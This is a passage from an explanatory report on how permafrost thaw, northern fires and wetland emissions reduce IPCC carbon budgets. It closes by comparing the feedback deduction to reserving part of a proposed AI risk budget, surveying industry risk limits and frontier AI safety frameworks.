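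The mistake is harder to spot because 495 and 500 are so close, and you can't tell from the headline figures that only one includes feedbacks. The IPCC also repeats the old allowance in AR6, as "up to 100" GtCO2 in one passage and "about 100" in another. Both passages describe the 2018 assessment, but someone searching the chapter for a feedback figure could take either as an instruction to deduct that amount.

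Misreading the units can cause a smaller error. Lamboll and colleagues list the feedback term as 26 ± 97 GtCO2 in their table of input values, without "per degree". They explain only in the methods that they multiply it by future warming. A reader who copied the value from the table would subtract 26 GtCO2 from the 1.5°C budget instead of 11.

### Plans for the next assessment

The IPCC has begun work on its Seventh Assessment Report (AR7). Forster and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that it was due in around two years, and offered their data as a reference point for the drafting. AR7 could keep the rate of 26 GtCO2 per degree or replace it.

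Until then, the feedback rate will probably stay in the annual budgets, because Forster and colleagues deliberately avoid approaches fundamentally different from AR6's. They update past warming every year, but the feedback rate is still based on studies available in 2021. Human-caused warming is rising by 0.27°C per decade, so the deduction for 1.5°C would shrink by about 0.7 GtCO2 a year and reach zero when average warming over a decade reaches the limit. The deduction would shrink even if new measurements showed that thawing ground was releasing more carbon than the IPCC had estimated.

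## Newer estimates of permafrost, fire and wetland emissions

Permafrost researchers objected to AR6's permafrost estimate within months of its publication, and several studies from 2026 estimate processes that it leaves out. Most of these studies find stronger warming feedbacks than the IPCC did. Other evidence suggests that forests and shrubs spreading in the far north could absorb much of the carbon that the soil loses.

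### The objection to AR6's estimate

In *Review of permafrost science in IPCC's AR6 WG1 report*, written for Woodwell Climate, Baillargeon, Natali and colleagues (2021) objected that the estimate is too low because it assumes a linear response to warming and leaves out abrupt thaw and fire. The omissions do bias it downwards, but assuming a linear response can make it too high at one level of warming and too low at another.

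Even emissions from gradual thaw are very uncertain. Natali led another paper that year, *Permafrost carbon feedbacks threaten global climate goals*, in PNAS. *Permafrost and wildfire carbon emissions indicate need for additional action* (Schädel, Gasser and colleagues, 2026) cites it and earlier work for a range of 22 to 550 GtCO2 from gradual thaw this century, from low to high emissions scenarios.

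As much as 80–90% of the carbon that fires release in the far north comes from below ground, because the soil itself burns. Global models usually include only the burning of trees, other plants and litter, so they tend to underestimate the region's fire emissions about tenfold. Fire also speeds up permafrost thaw. In western Canadian peatlands, bogs formed by collapsing ground developed almost three times as fast after a fire. In northern Alaska, burned land had nine times as much new ground collapse per unit area as unburned land.

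### Adding abrupt thaw and fire to a model

Three of the Woodwell Climate review's four authors also worked on the study by Schädel and colleagues, which quantifies the missing processes. The study used OSCAR, a compact climate model that imitates more complex ones. OSCAR already simulated gradual thaw by imitating four detailed land models.

For abrupt thaw, they adapted a 2020 study by Turetsky and colleagues that divides ice-rich land into hillslopes, mineral lowlands and peaty lowlands. As the planet warms, more of each type changes from stable to collapsing ground, and each stage has its own emissions of CO2 and methane. For fire, they used 12 publications to estimate how much burned area increases per degree of warming, and more than 500 field measurements to estimate how much carbon is lost when soil burns. They also estimated the extra thaw that follows a fire.

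They then ran the model without permafrost or northern soil fires and added the processes one at a time. Each run gave the CO2 that people could emit from 2025 without passing the temperature limit. The reductions below are averages over three scenarios, from strong emission cuts (SSP1-2.6) to weak ones (SSP4-6.0). The last column is the difference between the reductions at the two temperature limits, divided by the half degree between those limits.

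| Process added | Reduction for 1.5°C (GtCO2) | Reduction for 2°C (GtCO2) | Implied rate (GtCO2 per °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual thaw | 37 ± 30 | 83 ± 58 | 92 |
| Abrupt thaw | 35 ± 19 | 72 ± 24 | 74 |
| Fire and the thaw it causes | 51 ± 23 | 103 ± 32 | 104 |
| All processes | 124 ± 62 | 258 ± 96 | 268 |

The total is 25% ± 12% of the model's budget for 1.5°C and 17% ± 7% of its budget for 2°C, including gradual thaw, which AR6 already deducts. Without gradual thaw, abrupt thaw and fire together reduce the 1.5°C budget by 87 GtCO2 (about 18%) and the 2°C budget by 175 GtCO2 (about 12%). *Permafrost Thaw and Wildfires Continue to Decrease the Remaining Carbon Budget* (Klein, Imdieke and Pearson, 2026), a summary for the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, attributes the full 25% and 17% to abrupt thaw and fire, so deducting those percentages from AR6's budgets would count gradual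 thaw twice.

Schädel and colleagues also calculated how much CO2 the region releases per degree of warming. Gradual thaw releases 28 PgC (103 GtCO2), compared with 18 PgC in AR6. Including abrupt thaw and fire raises the estimate to 63 PgC (231 GtCO2), three and a half times AR6's central estimate and well above the top of its range. The middle half of the model runs gave 35 to 73 PgC, so many runs still fall within AR6's range.

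These results support the objection about missing processes more than the one about linearity. The reduction is roughly 330 GtCO2 per degree of warming above the 2012–2021 average, the model's starting point, for the 1.5°C limit and 290 for the 2°C limit. The reduction is therefore nearly proportional to warming, and the amount per degree falls slightly at the higher limit, whereas a critic of AR6 might expect it to rise.

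Most of the fire emissions come directly from burning soil, while the thaw that follows a fire adds little. The model may understate this extra thaw because its simulated fires can trigger new ground collapse for only one year. Schädel and colleagues made this cautious assumption because few studies have tracked ground temperatures for long after a fire.

Another simplification could make the total too high. The model does not explicitly separate carbon released by gradual thaw from carbon released by abrupt thaw and fire, so it could count some carbon more than once. The total could also be too low, because the model's store of frozen carbon is smaller than field estimates and leaves out deeper carbon that some collapses would expose. The model also assumes that abrupt thaw speeds up in step with gradual thaw and that burned area increases linearly with temperature. The researchers call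 their results "first-order estimates", which seems right.

The emission totals in the study look larger than the budget reductions. Permafrost and northern fires together release the equivalent of 387 to 624 GtCO2 between 2025 and 2100, and 7 to 15 GtCO2 a year by the end of the century. These totals depend heavily on how the researchers weighted methane, which accounts for 75–88% of the CO2-equivalent emissions from abrupt thaw. They counted its effect from the year of release to 2100, so a tonne of methane released in 2099 counts as about 109 tonnes of CO2, compared with about 28 if the effect is averaged over a century. The budget reductions don't depend on this weighting because OSCAR calculates the warming from methane directly.

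### Wetlands, lakes and fires across the world

Abernethy and colleagues found a much larger effect in September 2026. They used a simple climate model to estimate the extra warming that emissions from permafrost, wetlands, wildfires and inland waters would cause. Gizmodo's *Overlooked Climate Feedback Loops Could Make Global Warming 30% Worse* puts this warming at 0.2°C to 0.4°C by 2100, or 20% to 30% of the human-caused warming after 2020. It would be 0.2°C even if people reached net zero emissions, and 0.3°C if emissions continued at their current rate.

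The news site Common Dreams quotes a statement by co-author Schädel that permafrost accounts for half of the emissions. Its share of the warming may differ, because the four sources release different proportions of methane and CO2.

A conference abstract from earlier in 2026, *Future warming-induced emissions are substantial and poorly constrained*, appears to describe a preliminary version of the same work. Monteverde, Abernethy and colleagues (2026) used published relationships between temperature and emissions to calculate the emissions that a given amount of warming would cause. They then fed these back into MAGICC, the emulator that the IPCC used for non-CO2 warming. The feedbacks added 0.2 ± 0.1°C of warming by 2100 with strong emission cuts and 0.5 ± 0.1°C with weak ones. By then, they also added 70 ± 40 million tonnes of methane a year with strong cuts and 200 ± 70 million with weak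 ones.

If feedbacks amplify warming by 20%, people would cause about 0.83°C of each further degree and the feedbacks about 0.17°C. At AR6's TCRE, 0.17°C is equivalent to about 370 GtCO2, which gives a rough deduction per degree. With 30% amplification, the feedbacks would cause 0.23°C of each degree, equivalent to about 510 GtCO2. The warming feedbacks in AR6's deduction amount to 106 GtCO2 per degree, or only about 0.05°C.

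This conversion probably overstates how much anyone should add to the feedback deduction. The amplification includes wildfires worldwide, which some of the models behind TCRE already simulate. It also compares temperatures in 2100, when feedbacks have had decades to act, even in a scenario where people stopped adding CO2 earlier. And TCRE doesn't estimate the warming from methane well.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *Hidden Emissions from Wetlands, Wildfires and Permafrost* also reports that warming-induced emissions shorten the time left to meet the Paris goals by two to five years, or about 80 to 210 GtCO2 at emissions of 42 GtCO2 a year. Using a separate land model, Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Warming-induced CO₂, CH₄ and N₂O emissions from land ecosystems and wildfire feedbacks* that emissions from soils, wetlands and fires increase with warming and substantially reduce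 the remaining budget. The largest increases occur in the far north, fire-prone regions, tropical wetlands and intensively farmed land.

These studies are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of separate studies would be. Schädel worked on the OSCAR study, the abstract and the September paper, and the Environmental Defense Fund and Woodwell Climate helped lead the study on Paris timelines. The abstract also relied on permafrost estimates that others had already published.

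### When northern land becomes a carbon source

In most estimates, northern forests, tundra and soils together still absorb more carbon than they release. The models that informed AR6 mostly project that this will continue to 2100. Two studies from June 2026 tested that projection by adding processes those models leave out, and they reached different dates for when this net uptake would end.

Xi, Ciais and colleagues (2026), in *Net release of CO2 from thawing permafrost soil carbon predicted to occur*, added carbon from more than three metres below the surface. Some of it is in peat that has built up since the last ice age, and some is in Yedoma, thick deposits of ground rich in ice and carbon that formed during the ice age. They used the land model ORCHIDEE-MICT to simulate how both deposits formed, then projected how the land north of 30°N would respond to warming.

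*How a new permafrost climate model fits a dangerous pattern* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts the switch from carbon sink to carbon source in the 2050s. *Earth's permafrost could soon release hidden 'deep carbon,' supercharging warming* (Mogensen, 2026), an article in Scientific American, says it could happen by 2100, which is compatible but much less specific. Xi told Mogensen that the remaining carbon budget might have to be recalculated. Alberto Reyes, a permafrost researcher at the University of Alberta who was not involved, called the treatment of deep carbon an improvement but a first step.

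The study partly overlaps with the OSCAR results, because ORCHIDEE-MICT is also one of the four land models that OSCAR emulates for gradual thaw. But it adds deep carbon, which a model that stops at three metres cannot release.

As the Arctic warms, forests can spread north and shrubs can replace smaller plants, which stores more carbon. No model in the round that informed AR6 combined shifting vegetation with permafrost. Varney, Hooke and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Northern high latitudes could become a net carbon source below 2 °C*, using a recent version of JULES, the British land model. They ran it to 2300 with nine levels of climate sensitivity and 18 regional patterns of warming.

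They repeated the runs with the vegetation fixed in place, and again without permafrost carbon. The table shows the global warming at which more than half of the runs had become a carbon source:

| Version of the model | Strong emission cuts | Overshoot | Moderate cuts | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permafrost and changing vegetation | 1.6°C | 1.8°C | 4.3°C | 6.0°C |
| Permafrost, fixed vegetation | 1.2°C | 1.3°C | 1.4°C | 1.4°C |
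| Changing vegetation, no permafrost | Stays a sink | 1.6°C | Stays a sink | Stays a sink |

With high emissions, changing vegetation raises the temperature at which the switch occurs from 1.4°C to 6.0°C and delays it to about 2197. With moderate cuts, the central date is 2265. In both cases, plants benefit from more CO2 and longer, warmer summers, and for a long time they absorb more carbon than the soil loses.

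With strong emission cuts, changing vegetation raises the switching temperature by only 0.4°C. This case matters most for carbon budgets, because warming can stay within 1.5°C or 2°C only if emissions fall steeply. Once CO2 and temperature peak and begin to fall, plant growth slows quickly while the warmed soil keeps releasing carbon. The central estimate for the switch in this case is 2115, and only the runs with the highest climate sensitivity switch before 2100.

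An earlier study also found that 2°C of warming can strengthen the Arctic carbon sink while weakening the sink in high mountain areas, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Discover 2°C Warming Boosts Arctic Carbon Sink but Weakens Alpine One* (2025). However, Varney and colleagues cite research suggesting that parts of the tundra may already be a carbon source, and that the sink is growing only in ecosystems without permafrost.

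Measurements are not yet precise enough to show how strong the sink is. JULES simulates a present-day sink of 0.3 PgC a year, close to the 0.4 PgC estimated from observations. But that estimate ranges from a source of 2.5 PgC to a sink of 2.6 PgC, so almost any model's result would fall within it. JULES may also overestimate how easily forests spread. Researchers disagree about how far forests are moving north, and trees on thawing ground may use nutrients to stay upright instead of growing.

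The two land models leave out different things. The version of JULES that Varney and colleagues used has no carbon below three metres. When they added fire in a separate set of runs, emissions from burning rose by 41–181% by 2100, but the model still did not simulate soil or peat fires. The OSCAR study includes soil fires and abrupt thaw, but not the shifts in vegetation that could offset their emissions. A model with all these processes might give a result between the two.

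A date or temperature for the switch cannot be converted directly into a feedback deduction. The deduction depends on how much carbon the omitted processes add, which can be large even while the region remains a sink. If thaw halves the carbon that northern land absorbs, people can emit less even though the land is not a source. The extra plant growth cannot all be subtracted from the deduction, because TCRE already includes much of the growth that higher CO2 causes. More vegetation also darkens snowy land, which causes warming that a carbon balance does not include.

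### The new rates beside AR6's spread

AR6's 26 ± 97 GtCO2 per degree is the net effect of warming and cooling feedbacks, so the new estimates are not directly comparable with it. A fairer comparison replaces the terms in AR6's sum that each new estimate covers. For the OSCAR results, this means replacing AR6's 77 GtCO2 for permafrost, keeping its 30 for wetland methane and nitrous oxide, and subtracting its 80 for cooling by aerosols and chemistry. Abernethy and colleagues already include wetlands, so their result only needs the 80 subtracted.

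| Estimate | New warming estimate (GtCO2 per °C) | Net rate in AR6's sum (GtCO2 per °C) | Distance above AR6's 26 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schädel and colleagues, gradual thaw | 92 | 42 | 0.2 |
| The same, with abrupt thaw | 166 | 116 | 0.9 |
| The same, with fire as well | 268 | 218 | 2.0 |
| Abernethy and colleagues | about 370 to 510 | about 290 to 430 | 2.7 to 4.2 |

Gradual thaw leaves the net rate close to AR6's. Adding abrupt thaw raises it to the top of AR6's one-standard-deviation range (−71 to 123 GtCO2 per degree). Adding fire as well puts it about two standard deviations above the central value, and AR6's bell curve gives about a 2% chance of a higher rate. The converted result from Abernethy and colleagues lies outside the two-standard-deviation range, but it is the least reliable number in the table.

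Most of the ±97 spread comes from uncertainty about aerosols and chemistry, so a strong permafrost feedback can fall inside it even if the IPCC did not allow for abrupt thaw. AR6's range for permafrost alone, 14 to 175 GtCO2 per degree including methane, is a stricter test. The combined estimate for gradual and abrupt thaw, 166, is still within that range. Adding fire raises the total to 268, well above the range, but the range did not cover emissions from burning soil.

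The evidence therefore supports raising AR6's central estimate more strongly than it supports any particular new value. The OSCAR study alone would raise the net rate from 26 to between 116 and 218 GtCO2 per degree, depending on whether the deduction includes northern fires. Vegetation could lower that rate, and deep carbon could raise it.

### Why the percentages do not fit today's budget

The 25% figure invites a simple calculation. The latest budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026, so a reader might take a quarter off and get 98. Other uses of the same study give very different answers:

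| Method | 1.5°C budget left (GtCO2) |
|---|---|
| Take 25% off 130 | 98 |
| Subtract the full reduction of 124 | 6 |
| Subtract only abrupt thaw and fire, 87 | 43 |
| Replace AR6's net rate of 26 with 218 over the remaining 0.26°C | about 80 |

The first method fails because the 25% is a share of a much larger budget. The 124 GtCO2 reduction is a quarter of the roughly 500 GtCO2 that remains from 2025 in OSCAR when permafrost and northern soil fires are left out. Schädel and colleagues show how much the percentage depends on the starting budget. The 87 GtCO2 for abrupt thaw and fire is 17% of AR6's 500 GtCO2 budget from 2020, but 29% of the 305 GtCO2 that the Global Carbon Project gave for the start of 2025. It would be 67% of today's 130 GtCO2 budget.

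Subtracting tonnes solves that problem but creates others. The full 124 GtCO2 reduction includes gradual thaw, which the 130 GtCO2 budget already allows for. The 87 GtCO2 reduction excludes it, but both reductions apply to warming since 2012–2021. The latest budget starts from 2016–2025, when average warming was about 0.1°C higher, so less warming remains for the feedbacks to respond to.

The last method uses today's remaining warming and avoids deducting gradual thaw twice. It raises the feedback deduction from 7 to about 57 GtCO2. This cuts the remaining budget by more than a year of emissions, but leaves far more than the 6 GtCO2 in the second row. The method assumes that carbon release keeps pace with warming, which may not be true of ground that has already begun to thaw.

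The studies also measure effects over different periods. AR6's rate covers emissions by 2100, while OSCAR's budgets come from runs that continue to 2150 and stay below the limit throughout. The amplification of 20% to 30% comes from comparing temperatures in a single year, 2100. In the OSCAR study's scenario with strong emission cuts, more than 65% of the emissions from permafrost and fire between 2025 and 2100 come after 2050, long after the 1.5°C budget would run out at current emission rates.

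AR6 also gives its budgets for a stated chance of staying below the limit, while the OSCAR budgets are averages over model runs. An average can differ from the median, especially when a few runs have very strong feedbacks.

The largest mismatch is that the new studies mostly add warming feedbacks, while AR6's deduction also includes cooling ones. The OSCAR runs, for example, used aerosol and ozone effects that were fixed in advance and could not change as the planet warmed. If the cooling by aerosols and chemistry turned out to be zero, the net rate with all thaw and fire processes would be about 300 GtCO2 per degree instead of 218. If it were twice as strong, the rate would be about 140.

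## Time scales, overshoot and double counting

The newer studies mostly dispute the size of the deduction, but even an accurate rate per degree can give the wrong deduction. Thawing ground releases more carbon the longer it stays warm, and much of that carbon stays in the air even if the temperature later falls. The rate also has to change when modellers add permafrost to the models behind the rest of the budget, to avoid counting the same emissions twice.

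### Emissions after 2100

AR6's rate counts emissions only up to 2100, so it covers only the first part of a release that lasts for centuries. Gasser, Kechiar and colleagues (2018), in *Path-dependent reductions in CO2 emission budgets caused by permafrost carbon release*, estimated the rest with an earlier version of OSCAR, the compact climate model that Schädel and colleagues later extended. Their central estimates of the total release are:

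| Emissions scenario | By 2100 (PgC) | By 2200 (PgC) | By 2300 (PgC) | Share of the 2300 total released by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cuts (RCP2.6) | 27 | 39 | 47 | 57% |
| Moderate cuts (RCP4.5) | 35 | 64 | 89 | 39% |
| Weak cuts (RCP6.0) | 42 | 99 | 145 | 29% |
| Very high emissions (RCP8.5) | 59 | 150 | 212 | 28% |

The ranges are wide. With strong cuts, the release by 2300 could be anywhere from 15 to 93 PgC.

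These later emissions would shift AR6's balance between warming and cooling feedbacks toward warming. At a constant temperature, the cooling from aerosols stays roughly the same, while CO2 from thawing permafrost accumulates. With strong emissions cuts, the total release grows by a factor of about 1.7 between 2100 and 2300. If AR6's estimate for permafrost CO2 grew by the same factor and its other terms stayed fixed, the net deduction would rise from 26 to about 75 GtCO2 per degree.

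The IPCC gives no deduction for later centuries. It limits its budgets to the 21st century because some feedbacks depend on time, and its confidence in those budgets drops from medium to very low after 2100.

*Permafrost thaw impact on remaining carbon budgets and emissions pathways* (Georgievski, Kleinen and colleagues, 2024) reports runs of a full Earth system model to 2300, with and without permafrost carbon. An algorithm adjusted human emissions so that warming settled at 2°C or 3°C. At 2°C, thaw exposed 122 PgC, about three quarters of which reached the atmosphere by 2300, and the carbon budget fell by 115 PgC (about 420 GtCO2), or 13%. At 3°C, thaw exposed 229 PgC and the budget fell by 156 PgC (about 570 GtCO2), or 11%.

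For this century alone, the 2°C budget falls by 20%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *How Permafrost Thaw Diminishes the Remaining Carbon Budget*. The share is larger over the shorter period, even though permafrost has had less time to emit. One likely reason is that, in the run without permafrost, emissions are higher at first and CO2 has to be removed later, which narrows the gap between the two totals.

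As in the OSCAR study, the percentages apply only to the model's own budget. That budget is about 885 PgC for 2°C, nearly three times the 305 PgC that the institute quotes from the Global Carbon Project. The simulations also leave out abrupt thaw, which the institute's researchers are still working to represent better.

### Holding the temperature after net zero

Net zero covers only the CO2 that people emit and remove. In the simulations by Georgievski and colleagues, permafrost emits an average of about 0.3 PgC (1.1 GtCO2) a year in the 2°C case and 0.7 PgC (2.6 GtCO2) in the 3°C case. They found that permafrost emissions could temporarily peak at about 5 PgC a year, half of what people now emit from fossil fuels.

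The average for 2°C is less than 3% of current human emissions, but it adds up to about 110 GtCO2 per century. The ocean and plants would absorb some of this. People might have to remove the rest to keep the temperature from rising, which would make net human emissions negative.

Cui, Ji and Chen (2025), in *Permafrost response and feedback under temperature stabilization and overshoot scenarios*, simulated what would happen if nobody compensated for these emissions. They found emission paths that held warming at a chosen level in a model without permafrost carbon, then ran the same paths with permafrost carbon included, using 250 combinations of soil settings. By 2300, permafrost carbon had added 0.10°C of warming (range 0.06°C to 0.14°C) on the path designed for 1.5°C and 0.13°C on the path for 2°C, and the extra warming was still increasing on both.

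The budget equation could include some of this warming in the zero emissions commitment. Cui and colleagues cite a 2021 study by MacDougall in which permafrost added about 0.06°C in the 50 years after emissions stopped at a total of 1,000 PgC. At AR6's TCRE, that warming is equivalent to about 130 GtCO2. The IPCC assesses the commitment over half a century because that is roughly the time between net zero and 2100 in scenarios with strong emissions cuts. Neither the commitment nor the deduction therefore includes warming from permafrost in later centuries.

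Cutting emissions earlier can reduce the need for removals later. In the 2°C simulations by Georgievski and colleagues, the run without permafrost carbon needed negative emissions, but the run with permafrost carbon did not need negative fossil fuel emissions. The extra carbon made the algorithm cut emissions sooner, so they fell more smoothly. This result depends partly on how the algorithm responds to warming, but a government that allowed for permafrost from the start would also cut sooner.

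### Budgets for an overshoot

Cui and colleagues consider it unlikely that warming will stay below 1.5°C. People could still return to 1.5°C after an overshoot by removing CO2 from the air. Gasser and colleagues calculated how much permafrost would reduce the budget in that case, using 3,120 emission scenarios and imitating four land models. The table gives their average reductions, with the full range of results in brackets:

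| Path | Reduction for 1.5°C (GtCO2) | Reduction for 2°C (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stops when warming first reaches the limit | 30 (10–120) | 60 (10–200) |
| Warming never passes the limit | 60 (10–180) | 100 (20–270) |
| Warming never passes the limit, and people never achieve net CO2 removal | 90 (10–230) | 150 (30–340) |
| Warming passes the limit by 0.5°C and returns | 130 (30–300) | 190 (50–400) |
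| Warming passes the limit by 1°C and returns | 210 (50–430) | 270 (70–530) |

The deductions in the top row are too small for staying below a temperature limit, because they leave out the carbon that thawed permafrost emits after warming reaches the limit. That carbon would push the temperature past it. AR5 used the same method for its budgets from complex climate models, counting emissions only until warming reached the limit.

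An overshoot increases the reduction because permafrost affects the budget both before and after peak warming. If warming peaks at 2°C and then returns to 1.5°C, permafrost lowers the amount people can emit before the peak by 100 GtCO2 and raises the amount they must remove afterwards by about 30 GtCO2, for the total of 130 GtCO2 in the table.

The reduction therefore depends on net removals as well as the peak temperature. For a 2°C peak, it averages 100 GtCO2 across all scenarios that stay within that limit, 150 GtCO2 in those that never reach net removal, and 130 GtCO2 in those that bring warming back to 1.5°C. When large net removals begin, the temperature peaks within a few years, before much of the thawed carbon has reached the air. Without them, warming stops only through natural processes, and permafrost emissions can delay the peak for decades.

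The final temperature alone is also a poor guide to the size of the deduction. AR6's formula gives a deduction of 11 GtCO2 for 1.5°C with or without an overshoot, but in Gasser and colleagues' results, a 0.5°C overshoot raises the deduction for that limit from 60 to 130 GtCO2.

Using the peak temperature in AR6's formula would partly account for overshoot. For an overshoot from 1.5°C to 2°C, it would raise the deduction from 11 to 24 GtCO2, about the same proportional increase as Gasser and colleagues found. It works less well for the 2°C limit, where a 0.5°C overshoot would raise AR6's deduction by about half but nearly doubles theirs. It would also miss the effect of net removals on the peak.

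The overshoot figures have errors in both directions. Gasser and colleagues stop counting when the temperature returns to the limit, so they leave out the removals needed to keep it there. But their model warms somewhat too much in the scenario with strong cuts, which probably makes their estimate of the removals before that point too large. They assign no probabilities to their results, and suggest that careful policymakers might plan for the pessimistic end of the range.

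Total emissions still determine most of the warming, but the correction for permafrost depends on when people emit and remove CO2. In Gasser's results, permafrost reduces the remaining 2°C budget by 8% without an overshoot if people achieve large net removals, and by 13% if they never do. The reduction is 16% for a 0.5°C overshoot and 25% for a 1°C overshoot. In a statement from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, where he works, Gasser said that there is "no elementary proportionality" between cumulative CO2 emissions and global temperature (IIASA, 2018). That claim is stronger than his results support.

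### How much carbon returns after cooling

Lowering the temperature can prevent some of the loss. As Kopp and colleagues point out, a system that has passed a threshold may avoid part of the change if cooling comes before the change is complete. Cui and colleagues tested this for permafrost by comparing runs in which warming stayed at its peak with runs in which it returned to 1.5°C:

| Peak warming | Permafrost carbon lost by 2300 if warming stays at the peak (PgC) | Lost if warming returns to 1.5°C (PgC) |
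|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 54 | – |
| 2°C | 72 | 60 |
| 3°C | 106 | 78 |
| 4°C | 127 | 97 |

Returning from 3°C to 1.5°C prevents 28 PgC of loss, but the ground still loses 24 PgC more than if warming had never passed 1.5°C. These totals start from 1850–1900 and include carbon the ground has already lost, so subtracting them from today's budget would make it too small.

After an overshoot, permafrost area recovers much better than permafrost carbon. The area ends up only about 0.6 million km² smaller than it would have been without the overshoot, compared with a pre-industrial extent of 17 million km². The ground can refreeze within decades or centuries, but the old carbon it released took thousands of years to build up.

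New plant growth replaces some of the lost carbon. Soil across the whole permafrost region loses 61 PgC by 2300 if warming peaks at 3°C and returns to 1.5°C, compared with about 102 PgC if it stays at 3°C. After the 3°C and 4°C overshoots, the soil starts to gain carbon once warming settles at 1.5°C.

The model may exaggerate this recovery because it doesn't limit plant growth when nutrients are scarce. It also simulates carbon only in the top 3.35 metres and produces no methane, so it leaves out some of the warming that an overshoot would cause.

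### When the models already contain permafrost

Only two AR6 models, the American CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2-LM, included permafrost carbon. The IPCC still deducts the full permafrost estimate, so it may count a little of the effect twice.

A rough calculation shows that the overlap with TCRE is small. The deduction for permafrost is 33 GtCO2 at the 1.5°C limit, before the cooling feedbacks offset most of it. If all 11 models the IPCC compared had equal weight and the two with permafrost released as much carbon as AR6's central estimate, the overlap would be two elevenths of the 33 GtCO2, or 6 GtCO2. It is probably less, because TCRE describes warming after about 70 years of steadily rising CO2, when slow thaw has released little carbon.

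The zero emissions commitment could cause a larger overlap in future. If the IPCC raised its central value for the commitment from zero to include MacDougall's 0.06°C but kept the present deduction, it would double-count the permafrost carbon released between net zero and 2100.

Lamboll and colleagues define the feedback term as CO2 from feedbacks that TCRE does not cover. This definition rules out double counting in principle, but they use AR6's rate, so any overlap in that rate remains. They also treat TCRE, the zero emissions commitment and the feedbacks as independent, though they acknowledge that the three are probably related and that researchers have studied this too little.

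Lamboll and colleagues point out a similar problem with land. Definitions differ on where emissions from human land use end and natural carbon losses begin. If the terms of the equation use different definitions, the same carbon can be counted twice or missed. They recommend using one database's definition throughout.

As models come to include more of the feedbacks, the deduction has to shrink by the same amount. The table shows how this would work for AR6's 1.5°C budget if every model behind TCRE included AR6's central estimate for permafrost:

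| Step | Permafrost only in the deduction | Permafrost only in TCRE | Permafrost in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCRE (°C per 1,000 GtCO2) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| CO2 allowed from 2015 (GtCO2) | 730 | 697 | 697 |
| Minus emissions from 2015 to 2019 (GtCO2) | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Feedback adjustment (GtCO2) | −11 | +22 | −11 |
| Budget from January 2020 (GtCO2) | 509 | 509 | 476 |

Including permafrost raises TCRE by about 5%, which takes 33 GtCO2 off the budget. To avoid counting permafrost twice, the deduction then has to fall by the same amount, from 11 to −22 GtCO2. The negative deduction adds to the budget because the remaining cooling from aerosols and chemistry is stronger than the warming from wetland methane and nitrous oxide. Leaving the deduction at 11 GtCO2 would make the budget 33 GtCO2 too small, and setting it to zero would make it 22 GtCO2 too small.

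The deduction should shrink only for processes that the models simulate. If a model adds gradual thaw but not ground collapse or soil fires, researchers still need to deduct the effects of those two. They also need to know which version of a model produced a result, because the Max Planck Institute's model can run with or without permafrost carbon. Comparing the two runs shows how much to subtract from the deduction.

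## Withholding part of an AI risk budget on the same model

An AI risk budget would be a maximum total probability of catastrophic harm from AI, which a government or company could divide among hazards, models, developers or years. Anyone setting one would face the same problem as the IPCC, because the total has to cover hazards that nobody has modelled. One solution is to hold back part of the budget as a reserve that no modelled hazard may use. This reserve would serve the same purpose as the feedback deduction in a carbon budget.

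There does not seem to be a published proposal to apply the feedback deduction to an AI risk budget. The closest is the Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a web page that treats carbon budgets as a model for sharing out AI risk. It describes how a regulator could set a total, split it among sectors, organisations and systems, let organisations trade their shares, and tighten the total over time. Its only advice on omitted risks is to "build in safety margin", with no method for choosing the size. The comparison with the feedback deduction is therefore new, and the figures in its worked example are assumptions.

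### Risk limits in 2026

Other industries already limit the probability of harm, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

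Rocket launch rules come closest to a divided risk budget. US regulators used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The old limits add up to 90 in a million, and the extra 10 looks like rounding rather than a reserve.

Instead, AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company had ruled out some risks of "severe harm" without defining the term.

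*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, does include an explicit budget:

B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M)

B is the maximum allowable risk, and the three terms are the shares for datasets, hardware and models. A system is acceptable if its estimated risk is no greater than B. The three shares add up to B, so any hazard outside them has an implicit allowance of zero.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires AI companies that follow it to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, but it sets no number for the margin. The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around its safeguards. Companies may express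 the risk itself in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so the margin need not be a number.

This margin works more like choosing a 67% carbon budget over a 50% one than like the feedback deduction. Companies apply it to each risk they have identified, in case their assessment is wrong. They also have to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, but the code contains no instruction to set anything aside for hazards they have not assessed.

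Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, regularly publishes reports on its models' risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits it to assessing "the overall level of risk" in these reports. So far it has given these assessments in words, not numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings can't be subtracted from a risk budget because they show the direction of the change but not its size, which could be 1% of the acceptable total or all of it.

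### A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year

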